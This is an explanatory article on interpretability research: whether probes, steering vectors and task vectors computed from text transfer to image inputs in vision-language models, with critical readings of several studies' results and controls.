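# Transferring probes and steering vectors between text and image inputs

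## What probes and steering vectors are, and what it means to transfer one

A large language model processes text as a sequence of small pieces, called tokens, and predicts the next one. The model has many layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation or hidden state. GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, has 1,600 numbers per token at each layer. Training produces these numbers without labels for what they represent, but researchers have two simple tools for working with them. A probe is a small classifier that uses the activations to detect a concept, such as whether a sentence is happy or sad. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the activations while the model runs, to push its output towards a concept.

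Researchers have built most probes and steering vectors from text, but many language models now also take images as input. Transferring a probe or steering vector means computing it from one kind of input, such as sentences, and using it on the other, such as photographs, without recomputing it.

### How an image becomes tokens

The most common way to give a language model images is to attach a separate vision network to it. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) describes an image encoder f that turns the image I into a set of feature vectors, and a connector C that converts each vector to the length the language model uses. The language model takes as input the resulting image tokens, C(f(I)), followed by the text prompt and the tokens it has already generated.

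After that point the picture gets no special machinery. Every layer applies the same weights to image tokens and word tokens, and adds its result to the activation that it received:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Layerₗ(hₗ)

Each layer includes self-attention, which lets the activation at one position use information from activations at other positions. This is how the activation at a word after the picture can depend on what the picture shows. A model with this design is called an adapter-based vision-language model, and it outputs only text.

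The connector can be a single matrix. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) trained only a matrix to connect an image encoder to GPT-J, a text-only model, and kept the weights of both fixed. With CLIP as the encoder, each picture became 144 vectors of 4,096 numbers, and GPT-J could caption it. Developers more often use a small multi-layer network as the connector and then train further on image data, sometimes with the language model's layers frozen (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*). Either way, the multimodal model is built from a text-only one. For example, PaliGemma2-3B was built from Gemma2-2B. A vector from some layer of Gemma2-2B therefore has the right length to go into the same layer of PaliGemma2-3B, but whether it still means anything there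 has to be tested.

A unified multimodal model generates images as well as text. In the version that Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, study, image tokens are discrete codes, rather like words in a second vocabulary. One set of weights predicts the next item in a mixed sequence, whatever its type:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

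Zeng and colleagues note that some authors also use "unified" for models with mostly separate weights for text and images. They exclude such models because they want the same weights to process both. Their three models still use different kinds of image tokens. UniAR takes its codes from a vision encoder trained to align with language, while Emu3.5 and Liquid use codes trained to reconstruct pixels.

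### Directions, probes and steering

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space meant to correspond to a concept, such as the step from sad to happy. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) informally describes the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. The hypothesis fails for some features. For example, certain language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hypothesis becomes testable only when someone names the model, the location inside it, the feature and the dataset.

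A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations had only two numbers, that two happy sentences gave (3, 1) and (5, 1), and that two sad ones gave (1, 2) and (1, 0). The **difference-in-means vector** is the average over the happy inputs minus the average over the sad ones:

v = mean(h on happy inputs) − mean(h on sad inputs) = (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0)

The second number varies from sentence to sentence but on average does not vary with mood, so it cancels.

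Methods differ in how many examples they use and, more importantly, in what they subtract. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 texts that show the concept and 50 that lack or oppose it. Zeng and colleagues use 100 matched pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", read the activation at the last word, and rescale the result to length one. Gan and colleagues, who call the method mean shift, choose one word in each sentence that signals the concept and subtract the average activation over the other words in the same sentences. A "spatial" vector from Zeng and colleagues therefore points from left to right, whereas a "spatial relationship" vector from Gan and colleagues points from ordinary words towards words about position in general.

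A **linear probe** gives each activation a score:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and w·h means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. The constant b shifts the score up or down. Training picks w and b so that happy inputs score above zero and sad ones below. In the toy case, w = (1, 0) and b = −2.5 works, since the happy sentences score 0.5 and 2.5 and both sad ones score −1.5. Alain and Bengio (2016, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*) put this kind of classifier on every layer of image-recognition networks, using the many-class form softmax(Wh + b). They compared probes to thermometers, because a probe measures the network without changing it.

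The weights w are also a direction, and they can lie very close to the difference in means. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed both from short film reviews with one adjective swapped, such as "incredible" for "horrible". In the first layer of GPT2-small, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Changing only the adjective helps isolate sentiment. Park and colleagues point out that a probe for French can also pick up maleness if its training texts are disproportionately about men. A difference in means computed from the same texts would have the same fault.

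**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the activation and lets the model carry on from there:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. With α = 0.5, a neutral toy activation of (2, 1) becomes (3.5, 1), and its probe score rises from −0.5 to 1.0. The score always changes by α(w·v), even if the later layers ignore the direction, so steering has to be tested on the model's output. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference while a model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The continuation changed from an insult to a declaration of love. They needed only one pair of prompts, but still had to choose the layer, the strength and the position in the text at which to add the vector.

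Some researchers steer by adding a probe's weights w instead of computing v by subtraction. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) does this with the prompt "Describe the image briefly" to test whether its probes' directions affect the description. But a probe's weights are meant to be multiplied with activations, and nothing guarantees that adding them to an activation changes it sensibly. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) warns that doing so may shift other concepts as well. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) makes the broader point that a direction that is good for reading a concept may not be good for controlling it. So a probe that works on images is not yet evidence that the same direction will steer on images.

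Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation h as a fixed vector b plus a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with nearly all of the weights f equal to zero. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few dictionary entries. Each entry d is a direction, and a person can often tell what it stands for by looking at the words on which its f is large. To get a vector for a concept, Gan and colleagues ran relevant words through existing autoencoders, kept the most active entries, used another language model to discard those that were off the subject, and averaged the rest. In each layer, fewer than ten of the dictionary's 16,000 or 32,000 entries matched any of their visual concepts.

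### The three parts of a transfer claim

"The happiness vector transfers to images" is too vague to be true or false. Lee and colleagues' demand for a named model, location, feature and dataset applies to it with some force, because going from text to images changes the dataset and often changes the model and the location too. A usable claim states three things:

- **The source**: the inputs that the direction came from, and the model that processed them.
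- **The tokens**: the positions at which someone reads the direction or adds it. These may be image tokens, or words in a prompt that contains an image, or tokens that the model is generating.
- **The output**: what the experimenter measured, such as a probe's accuracy, the answers to questions about a picture, or the look of a generated picture.

To test whether a steering vector transfers from text to images, a researcher could compute a happy-minus-sad vector from sentences in a text-only model. They would then add it to the image tokens of a portrait with a neutral face in a vision-language model built on that text model, ask how the person feels, and count how often the answer is "happy".

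| Change to the experiment | What success would now show |
|---|---|
| None | A direction from the text-only model still acts on image tokens after image training |
| Source: run the sentences through the vision-language model itself | Text and images share a usable direction in one model; nothing about whether the older model's direction survived |
| Tokens: add the vector to the words of the question | The vector still affects words when a picture is present, perhaps just as it would without one |
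| Output: score correct answers over happy and sad portraits | The vector makes the model more accurate, which a constant push towards "happy" has no obvious way of doing |

The change of tokens matters most for someone reading the literature, since adding a vector to the question's words can have a large effect in a "multimodal" experiment even when the image tokens contribute nothing to it. Whether adding a vector to the text also changes the image tokens depends on the model. In Idefics3, one of the models that Gan and colleagues steer, each token can attend only to earlier ones, so adding a vector to a question that follows the picture doesn't change the image tokens. In PaliGemma2, the image tokens and the instruction attend to each other, so the same addition also changes the image tokens at later layers.

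Published experiments differ in where the vector comes from, where it is added and how its effect is measured. Gan and colleagues take vectors from the text-only model that the multimodal model was built from. They add them to image tokens, word tokens or both, reporting each separately, and measure accuracy on questions about pictures. Zeng and colleagues take each vector from the same unified model that they steer. They add it to all the tokens that the model generates, and for text also to the phrase in the prompt that names the subject. A second AI model then compares each output with an unsteered one, without being told which is which, and picks the one that shows more of the concept. Both studies test transfer from text to images, but these differences mean their results can't be compared directly.

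The steering vectors of Parekh and colleagues are hard to classify as text-derived or image-derived. They show the model the same image twice, once followed by text displaying the behaviour they want and once by text displaying the opposite, and subtract the resulting activations. The vector captures a difference in wording, not a difference between pictures, but it is not text-derived in the strict sense of being computed from text inputs alone. Its success on images would not count as transfer.

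The natural comparison for a transfer result is the same-modality baseline, the result of testing a direction on the kind of input it came from. Recovery is the transferred vector's steering effect divided by that baseline, so an effect of 0.6 against a baseline of 0.8 is a recovery of 0.75. Parekh and colleagues also test a random vector of the same length as the real one as a control, because adding a large enough vector in any direction will change what a model writes.

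### Why researchers want directions to transfer

Matched text pairs take little effort to make. Zeng and colleagues had a language model list varied subjects, then put them into a fixed template to produce pairs of sentences that differed in one word. Zou and colleagues find that 5 to 128 examples are typically enough to extract a direction from text.

Two pictures that differ only in mood are much harder to find. Zeng and colleagues generated a neutral image, then had an editing model make the person happier in one copy and sadder in another while keeping the subject, pose, framing and background fixed. They checked every pair by eye and redid the failures, which were fewer than 5%. They switched to other image models for size, depth and left versus right because the usual editor was less reliable for these. Ordinary photographs would work even less well, since happy people in photographs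 also tend to be at parties, outdoors or facing the camera, and the average would include those differences too.

Researchers would also like to reuse tools already built for text models. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and public sets already exist for the text models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which is a main reason Gan and colleagues work from the text-only ancestor. Transfer from images to text is appealing too, for concepts such as image resolution that are easier to show than to describe. But text and images occupy separate regions of activation space, a separation called the modality gap, so it is far from obvious that a direction from one region should work in the other.

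Someone who borrows a text vector for use on images can skip making a hundred matched pairs of pictures, but still needs some pictures to choose the layer and strength at which to add the vector. Zeng and colleagues apply a vector computed from one modality to the other without adjusting it, but they choose the range of strengths separately for each model and setting, because text and image generation tolerate very different amounts of steering and transferred vectors need greater strengths. Gan and colleagues describe a grid search as the way to find the best layer and strength.

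## Text-derived vectors used to improve answers about images

Vision-language models miscount objects and confuse left with right in pictures, although language models do far better on the same problems in text. Gan and colleagues tried to narrow that gap by steering three vision-language models with vectors from the text-only models they were built on: Gemma2-2B for PaliGemma2-3B, Gemma2-9B for PaliGemma2-10B, and Llama-3.1-8B for Idefics3-8B.

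The work appeared as a preprint in May 2025 and then at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. In the ACL abstract, Gan and colleagues report the same main gains as in the preprint: up to 7.3 percentage points on questions about spatial relations, up to 3.3 on counting, and 34.2 on CLEVR, a separate counting dataset. The preprint breaks these gains down by model, method and token type, which is important for judging whether they count as transfer to images.

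### Adding a text "red" to a yellow-orange image

In the simplest experiment, Gan and colleagues gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image (#FFB400). They took a direction for "red" from Gemma Scope, the public set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, scaled it to length one, and added it at layer 20 to the image tokens only. They then tracked the probability the model gave each colour name as they increased the steering strength α. Yellow-orange was the most likely answer at low α, orange peaked at α = 50, and red was the most likely beyond 75. Similarly, a "blue" vector moved a green image through teal to blue and a red image through purple to blue, and a "red" vector moved a purple image through pink to red.

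This is good evidence that the vectors transfer to image tokens. They were derived from text and applied to the picture's tokens, and the output changed as their labels predict. Different vectors also pushed the output towards different colours, which a general disturbance of the activations could not do.

It is less clear what the vector changed. In a blog post about the work, Gan and colleagues write that steering alters how the model sees and not only what it says. But every answer in the test was a colour name. The steered image tokens may have passed something close to the word "red" on to the answer, and the model may have answered "orange" at middling strengths because a language model's representation of that word lies near both "red" and "yellow". A question whose answer depends on colour but isn't a colour name, such as whether the square matches a second square beside it, would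 help to separate the two accounts, but the preprint contains none.

In the colour test, steering also made the answers wrong by replacing the correct answer, "yellow-orange", for a yellow-orange image. Whether text vectors can make answers more accurate is a separate, harder question.

### Vectors for position and number

For the accuracy experiments, Gan and colleagues wrote 20 sentences for each of four kinds of visual concept: spatial relationship, counting, attribute and entity. The anchor is the word that signals the concept, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table", "three" in "There are three apples in the basket", "red" in "The red car stopped at the light" and "dog" in "The dog barked at the mailman".

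The sparse autoencoder, difference in means and linear probe methods all used the same 20 sentences. Because each activation contains far more than 20 numbers, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of these sentences perfectly, whether or not the separation is meaningful. For the probe, the researchers therefore first reduced the activations to ten dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They then trained the probe on the reduced activations and mapped its weights back to full size.

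None of these vectors encodes the answer to a particular question. The counting vector averages over number words, so it cannot indicate that there are four cups, and the spatial vector cannot favour "left" over "right". If adding one of them raises accuracy, it must do so indirectly, perhaps by increasing the influence of information about position or number on the answer.

The test questions came from CV-Bench, a set of 2,638 questions about images in four categories. The main results cover two of these, relation and count. In each category, Gan and colleagues set aside 150 questions for testing and used the other 500 to 600 to choose the layer and strength. Each search covered up to 96 combinations of 16 layers and 6 strengths, and they kept the one with the highest accuracy. They chose the 16 layers by cutting off attention to the image tokens after each layer in turn and measuring how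 far performance fell, to find where the model uses the image.

For spatial relations in PaliGemma2-3B, the best setting was layer 5 with strength 1.0, the earliest layer and highest strength in the search grid, so a better setting may lie outside the grid.

### Steering the question and steering the picture

Gan and colleagues found these percentage-point changes in accuracy on the 150 test questions when they steered different tokens with the difference-in-means vectors.

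| Model | Questions | Unsteered accuracy (%) | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | Relation | 76.0 | +7.3 | +2.7 | +5.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Relation | 79.3 | +4.0 | −0.7 | +4.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | Relation | 73.3 | +6.7 | +3.3 | +7.3 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Count | 59.3 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Count | 63.3 | +0.7 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | Count | 59.3 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

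On relation questions, steering the text tokens added 27 correct answers out of 450 across the three models combined, while steering the image tokens added 8. On counting questions, steering the image tokens helped more, adding 8 correct answers compared with 3 for the text tokens, but these numbers are tiny.

So most of the improvement on spatial relations came from adding a text vector to text. The clearest evidence is from Idefics3, where adding a vector to the question raised accuracy by 6.7 points. The question follows the picture, so the vector could not reach the image tokens. It must have acted while the model was processing the question, perhaps by changing which information the question's tokens took from the picture. In PaliGemma2, a vector added to the question does reach the image tokens in later layers, so it is harder to tell whether the effect came through the question tokens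 or the image tokens.

The result still suggests that a direction computed in Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 remains useful after the model is trained on images, which was not guaranteed. But this is transfer from a text-only model to its multimodal descendant, and the direction works best on text tokens, the kind it was computed from. A result of 8 answers out of 450 is weak evidence that a text direction improves the processing of the image itself.

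The other two methods make the pattern less clear but do not refute it. On relation questions, the autoencoder vector helped Idefics3 more when added to image tokens (+4.7) than to text tokens (+2.7), but it did not help PaliGemma2-10B, whichever tokens it was added to. Adding the probe vector to image tokens alone changed relation accuracy by less than a point in all three models.

The preprint is inconsistent about its best result. In the results table, PaliGemma2-3B reaches 83.3% on relation questions when only text tokens are steered and 81.3% when text and image tokens are both steered. In the prose, Gan and colleagues attribute the 83.3% to steering both. They also write that steering both gave the strongest gains, which is true of Idefics3 on relation questions but not of PaliGemma2-3B. The table is more reliable because its entries agree with one another. Adding the vector to image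 tokens as well made PaliGemma2-3B slightly worse, and the prose obscures this result, the most informative in the experiment.

The preprint and ACL abstracts contain a similar error about counting. They attribute the 3.3-point gain to difference in means, but in the preprint's table that gain came from the sparse autoencoder vector, added to both kinds of token in PaliGemma2-3B. Difference in means improved counting by at most 2.7 points.

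### How much a gain of 7.3 points is worth

On 150 questions, 7.3 points is 11 more correct answers. For a model that is right 76% of the time, one standard error on a score from 150 questions is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 150) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 points. The gain is therefore roughly two standard errors of a single score.

That comparison is only approximate because the steered and unsteered models answered the same questions, so the right calculation depends on how many answers steering corrected and how many it spoiled. If it corrected 11 and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 0.1% of the time. If it corrected 20 and spoiled 9, the net gain would still be 11, but the probability would be about 6%. Gan and colleagues give no such counts for CV-Bench and ran no significance test on it.

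Choosing the layer and strength on separate questions was sound, since the test questions could not influence that choice. But the "up to 7.3 points" figure is the largest of many results on the test questions. For relation alone there are 27 combinations of model, method and token type, and the largest of 27 noisy results will usually overstate the true effect.

The consistency of the results is more persuasive than the largest gain. Difference in means raised relation accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and token type, and in the ninth it led to one fewer correct answer. Noise would have produced more losses, but the nine results are not independent because they all use the same 150 questions. For counting, the gains of one to four answers are too small to distinguish from no effect.

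Gan and colleagues also compared steering with prompting. They had GPT-4o write 30 instructions of 5 to 50 words for each concept, such as a reminder to emphasise the objects' positions, and kept the one that worked best on the training questions. On relation questions, the chosen instruction lowered accuracy by 2 points in both PaliGemma2 models and raised it by 2 in Idefics3. Prompting did poorly here even though it had been the most effective way to control text-only models in an earlier comparison of methods. This makes it less likely that the vectors only did what a well-worded reminder would do. The comparison slightly favoured steering, though, because prompting had 30 attempts while steering had up to 96 for every combination of vector and token type.

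### Five datasets without further tuning

The larger gains were on other datasets. Gan and colleagues kept the layer and strength that had worked best on CV-Bench, using the relation settings for datasets about position and the count settings for datasets about number. The only setting they tuned for each dataset was whether to steer text tokens, image tokens or both. They chose it using 25 or 50 of the dataset's questions and scored the model on the rest.

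Three of the datasets test position. What'sUp-A has 408 photographs of two household objects, one on, under, left of or right of the other. What'sUp-B has 412 similar photographs in which the objects are closer in size. The third, part of the BLINK benchmark, has questions about which of two boxes drawn on a picture fits an object better. CLEVR and Super-CLEVR test counting. These are the percentage accuracies before and after steering with difference in means.

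| Dataset | PaliGemma2-3B | PaliGemma2-10B | Idefics3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | 62.7 → 75.4 | 68.5 → 74.9 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| What'sUp-B | 60.6 → 60.3 | 81.8 → 82.1 | 52.0 → 63.4 |
| BLINK | 41.2 → 44.3 | 51.6 → 57.7 | 53.6 → 55.7 |
| CLEVR | 52.4 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 80.4 | 59.8 → 94.0 |
| Super-CLEVR | 26.9 → 33.1 | 40.0 → 44.6 | 66.5 → 68.5 |

Difference in means gained an average of 7.6 points over all fifteen cells, compared with 6.0 for the autoencoder vectors, 3.9 for the probe vectors and 1.0 for prompting. Without CLEVR, the average for difference in means falls to about 4.5.

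The gain from spatial vectors on one What'sUp dataset did not predict the gain on the other. The vectors improved both PaliGemma2 models on What'sUp-A, by as much as 15.8 points with the probe vector, but had little effect on What'sUp-B, where changes ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 0.6 across all three methods. Idefics3 showed no real gain on A but gained 11.5 points on B. Greater difficulty doesn't explain PaliGemma2-10B's lack of improvement on B, since it scored 81.8% there unsteered, compared with 68.5% on A. The sample sentences are about "on" and "under", which are relations that occur in A, while the example printed from B offers "behind" and "in front of". This difference could explain the PaliGemma2 results but not those for Idefics3.

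The BLINK gains are only 3, 6 and 2 more correct answers on the 97 questions left after Gan and colleagues set aside 25 of the original 122. Guessing would score about 50% on two-choice questions like their example, and PaliGemma2-3B scored below that even with steering.

CLEVR, a dataset of simple computer-generated scenes, shows the opposite. Gan and colleagues sampled 500 counting questions from it. With difference in means, Idefics3's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%, or 154 more correct answers out of 450. The autoencoder vector raised it to 88.0% and the probe vector to 84.4%, while the best prompt reached 65.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from difference in means runs from 29.1 to 39.1 points, so noise cannot explain it.

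Gan and colleagues suggest that the models may have had counting abilities that they did not use on images until they were steered. That is possible, but unsteered Idefics3 scored higher on Super-CLEVR than on CLEVR, even though Super-CLEVR has more complex scenes. Gan and colleagues call this result curious. Some of the model's errors on CLEVR may therefore come from something other than an inability to count.

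One possible explanation is that the counting vector corrected the form of the answers. The CLEVR prompt included an instruction to respond only with the number, and the vector points from ordinary words towards number words. If Idefics3 sometimes answered in a form that the scoring rejected, steering towards number words could have fixed those answers without improving its counting. Gan and colleagues never steer the output token, but they don't say whether the last token of the prompt counts as text, and the model produces the first token of its answer from the activation there. Sorting the wrong answers into miscounts and badly formed replies would test this explanation, but Gan and colleagues don't report this analysis.

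It is also unclear whether the steering on CLEVR was applied to text tokens, image tokens or both, because this choice was made separately for each dataset and the published accuracies do not show which option was chosen. The gain of 34.2 points could therefore have come entirely from adding number-word activations to the words of the question.

Gan and colleagues tested significance on What'sUp-A and CLEVR, which they chose because steering had helped most on those datasets. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that went from wrong to right with the number that went from right to wrong. Steering with difference in means changed accuracy significantly in five of six cases, all except Idefics3 on What'sUp-A. The reported gain for PaliGemma2-10B on CLEVR is 9.8 points in the results but 12.0 in the significance analysis, though either would be significant. The test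 can show that adding a given vector at a given setting changed accuracy, but not whether the concept in the vector mattered.

### Random vectors and unrelated concepts

Adding any vector to a model's activations can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the concept the vector is meant to represent. If a model picks answer (A) too often, for example, a vector that makes (B) more likely will improve its score on multiple-choice questions, whether the vector was derived from words about position or chosen at random. Searching over 96 settings makes such an accidental gain easier to find, and the gain will carry over to new questions if the model is biased towards (A) on those too.

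A random-vector control measures how much of the gain could arise in this way. The experimenter draws a vector of random numbers, rescales it to the length of the real vector, and repeats the entire procedure with it, including the search for the best layer and strength. Without that search, the comparison would favor the real vector, whose setting was chosen from 96. Repeating this with, for example, 20 random vectors gives a range of gains unrelated to the concept. If the real vector gains 7 points and the random ones gain between −1 and 2, the direction matters, but if the random ones sometimes gain 6, it may not.

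Outperforming random directions is a fairly weak test, though. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular direction the model uses, so the later layers may largely ignore it. A stricter control is an unrelated-concept vector, computed by the same method from words unrelated to the task, such as words about weather, and used on questions about position. This vector resembles real activations and includes whatever generally separates a sentence's marked words from its other words. If it helps as much as the spatial vector, the gain does not depend on the spatial meaning.

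The preprint has no random-vector control, which is a notable gap in a steering paper. Other steering work on vision-language models, such as that of Parekh and colleagues, includes one. The preprint's significance tests do not make up for this, because they compare the steered model only with the unsteered one.

In the closest experiment to an unrelated-concept control, Gan and colleagues applied each concept's vector to each CV-Bench task, using PaliGemma2-3B and difference in means. The attribute vector, made from words such as "red" and "beautiful", improved accuracy on relation questions, and the entity vector, made from words such as "dog" and "tree", improved it by a smaller amount. Gan and colleagues suggest that a better grasp of attributes and entities helps the model identify the objects whose positions the question asks about.

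That explanation is reasonable, since answering a question about where the cup is requires finding the cup. We would also expect this result if many word-derived vectors gave a small improvement at their best setting. Each cell in the grid has its own layer and strength, so the attribute vector could be given a favourable setting for relation questions. Neither explanation fits well with the idea that the spatial vector works because it is spatial. The four concepts were too closely related to serve as a control, because every question about a picture involves objects and their properties. A vector for verb tense or weather would have been a more useful control.

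The search used only positive strengths. A simpler check would have been to subtract the spatial vector, which should lower accuracy on relation questions if the model uses that direction to answer them. If adding and subtracting it both improved accuracy, the direction would be acting as a disturbance.

The colour test is much smaller than the accuracy tests, but it gives stronger evidence that its vectors represent the intended concepts. Its red and blue vectors served as controls for each other, and each produced the colour it stood for. No comparable result shows that the spatial vector represents position or that the counting vector represents number.

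Two other comparisons are missing. Gan and colleagues did not measure the vectors' effect on text questions in the parent models, so there is no same-modality baseline from which to compute recovery. They also leave vectors extracted directly from the vision-language model to future work. Anyone with the 500 to 600 labelled picture questions used in each search could also compute a vector from the pictures, or train the model a little on those questions, and would want to know which of the three methods works best.

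## Task vectors: instructions learned from text examples and applied to images

A task vector represents a task to perform on the input, such as naming the capital of a given country, whereas the vectors that Gan and colleagues added each represented a kind of content, such as colour or position. The model infers the task from a few solved examples, and the experimenter copies the activation that encodes it, without writing the task down or subtracting one set of sentences from another.

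### Copying a task out of a prompt

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can answer "Yellow" without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the earlier layers compress the examples into a single activation at the last arrow, and that the later layers apply it to the query. They tested this by running the model twice:

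1. In the first run, the model reads the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →". The experimenter copies the activation at the last arrow after layer l. This copy is the task vector, θ. The dummy query keeps information about the real query out of it.
2. In the second run, the model reads only "Corn →", with no examples. At layer l, the experimenter replaces the activation at the arrow with θ, and the remaining layers run as usual.

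Replacing an activation in this way is called patching. Unlike steering, which adds to the activation, patching overwrites it. The experimenter therefore chooses a layer but not a strength, and the model loses whatever it had stored at that position by layer l.

Hendel and colleagues tested text models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 simple tasks, such as translation and finding antonyms. Models patched with a task vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, accuracy was 10–20%. The vector could also override examples. When the prompt's examples showed picking the last item of a list, but the vector came from examples of picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

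### Applying a text task to a picture

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, asked whether a task vector made from text would work on a picture. They first posted the work in October 2024. They wrote six tasks, each with a text version and an image version of the input:

- a country's capital, and its currency (the image is a flag);
- an animal's Latin name, and the word for its young;
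- the colour of a fruit or vegetable, and its flavour.

The answers are always words. To make a vector from text, the researchers showed the model five pairs such as "Greece" and "Athens" and copied the activation at the colon just before an answer. They then gave the model an image of a flag with no examples or instruction, and patched the vector in at the matching colon. The model was supposed to name the country's capital, and they counted an answer as correct if its first token matched the label. They tested each task on 100 queries and used 30 others to choose the layer.

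The three parts of the transfer claim here are the source, which is a set of text examples; the output, which is a one-word answer; and the patched token, which is the colon that follows the picture. No image token is patched. Because the patch overwrites the colon's activation, the later layers must get the flag's identity from the image tokens through attention. A working patch therefore shows that a task from text can operate on information from a picture. This differs from the claim that a text direction for "red" means red in an image token.

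LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 are adapter-based models built on the text models Vicuna and Mistral, while Mantis-Fuyu descends from a model trained on text and images together from scratch. Without a patch, all three answered at most 1% of image queries correctly, which is unsurprising, since an image of a flag alone doesn't indicate what the user wants. With text-derived vectors, they answered 32%, 31% and 51% correctly.

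A random vector is a less important control here than in the work of Gan and colleagues, because a general disturbance is very unlikely to make a model name the capital of the country whose flag it sees. But a vector could convey the likely answers without conveying the task. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 31% on food flavours, the same as the text vector scored in LLaVA. That strategy would score 0% on capitals, where the vectors scored 31%, 32% and 61%, so the results on capitals are better evidence that the vectors convey the task.

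Patching also scored higher than putting the same text examples in the prompt before the picture. Prompting scored 18%, 9% and 18%, and it often failed because the model described the picture or repeated the input instead of following the pattern.

### All four combinations

Luo and colleagues also made vectors from image examples, such as five flags with their capitals, and applied both the text and image vectors to text and image queries. These are the average accuracies over the six tasks, in percent. LLaVA has no results for image examples because it cannot learn from them in a prompt.

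| Vector from → applied to | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text examples → image queries | 32 | 31 | 51 |
| Image examples → image queries | – | 20 | 31 |
| Text examples → text queries | 59 | 34 | 65 |
| Image examples → text queries | – | 25 | 42 |

On image queries, task vectors from text examples gave higher accuracy than vectors from image examples, by 11 percentage points in Mantis-Fuyu and 20 in Idefics2. Text examples also gave higher accuracy on text queries, by 9 and 23 points respectively. Luo and colleagues write these gaps with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. The 20-point gap is a relative improvement of about 65%.

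The table suggests that text examples produce better task vectors than image examples for both image and text queries. In Idefics2, vectors from text examples score 20 points higher than vectors from image examples on image queries and 23 points higher on text queries. In Mantis-Fuyu, the differences are 11 and 9 points. Because the advantage hardly depends on the type of query, crossing from one modality to the other seems to lower scores little by itself. Better vectors from text examples could explain why tasks appear to transfer well from text to images and badly the other way.

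Recovery is misleading here. In Idefics2, the text-derived vector scores 51% on images and 65% on text, a recovery of 78%. The image-derived vector scores 42% on text and 31% on images, a recovery of about 135%. The image-derived vector is weaker on both kinds of input, and its recovery is higher mainly because text queries are easier. The model can read a country's name instead of having to recognise its flag.

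One task accounts for much of the gap in Idefics2. On the names of young animals, image-derived vectors scored 3% on image queries and 4% on text queries, while text-derived vectors scored 62% and 54%. Without that task, the advantage of text examples falls from 20 points to 11 on image queries, and from 23 to 17 on text queries. The range "11 to 20" comes from six small tasks and only two models.

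The comparison also omits putting the image examples in the prompt, which most users would try first. Idefics2 scored 43% with image examples in the prompt, 12 points higher than with a vector derived from image examples. Text-derived vectors beat the best use of image examples by 8 points in Idefics2 and 11 in Mantis-Fuyu. Luo and colleagues give the range as 8 to 13 points in the main text, but the 13 is Mantis-Fuyu's gain over image prompting, which was not its strongest baseline.

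### Why text examples might make better vectors

Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples add a recognition step. To learn "country to currency" from flags, the model must first identify the countries, and if it misidentifies some, the examples no longer fit one rule. This would make the task vector noisier. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples before it, in which case a misidentified flag would add an error directly to the vector.

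The vectors themselves offer some support. Luo and colleagues used the model's output layer to find the words each vector most resembled. For food flavour, the text-derived vector gave "flavor", "taste" and "mild", while the image-derived one gave "yes", "none" and "anger". For capitals, both gave "headquarters" and "cities".

The recognition account also implies that image examples should work better than text examples when the hard part of the text version is recognizing what it describes. Luo and colleagues tried this with descriptions of logos, cartoon characters and memes, such as a white ghost on a yellow background for Snapchat. They show cases in which image-derived vectors gave the right answer and text examples in the prompt did not, but they report no accuracy for these tasks, so the prediction remains largely untested.

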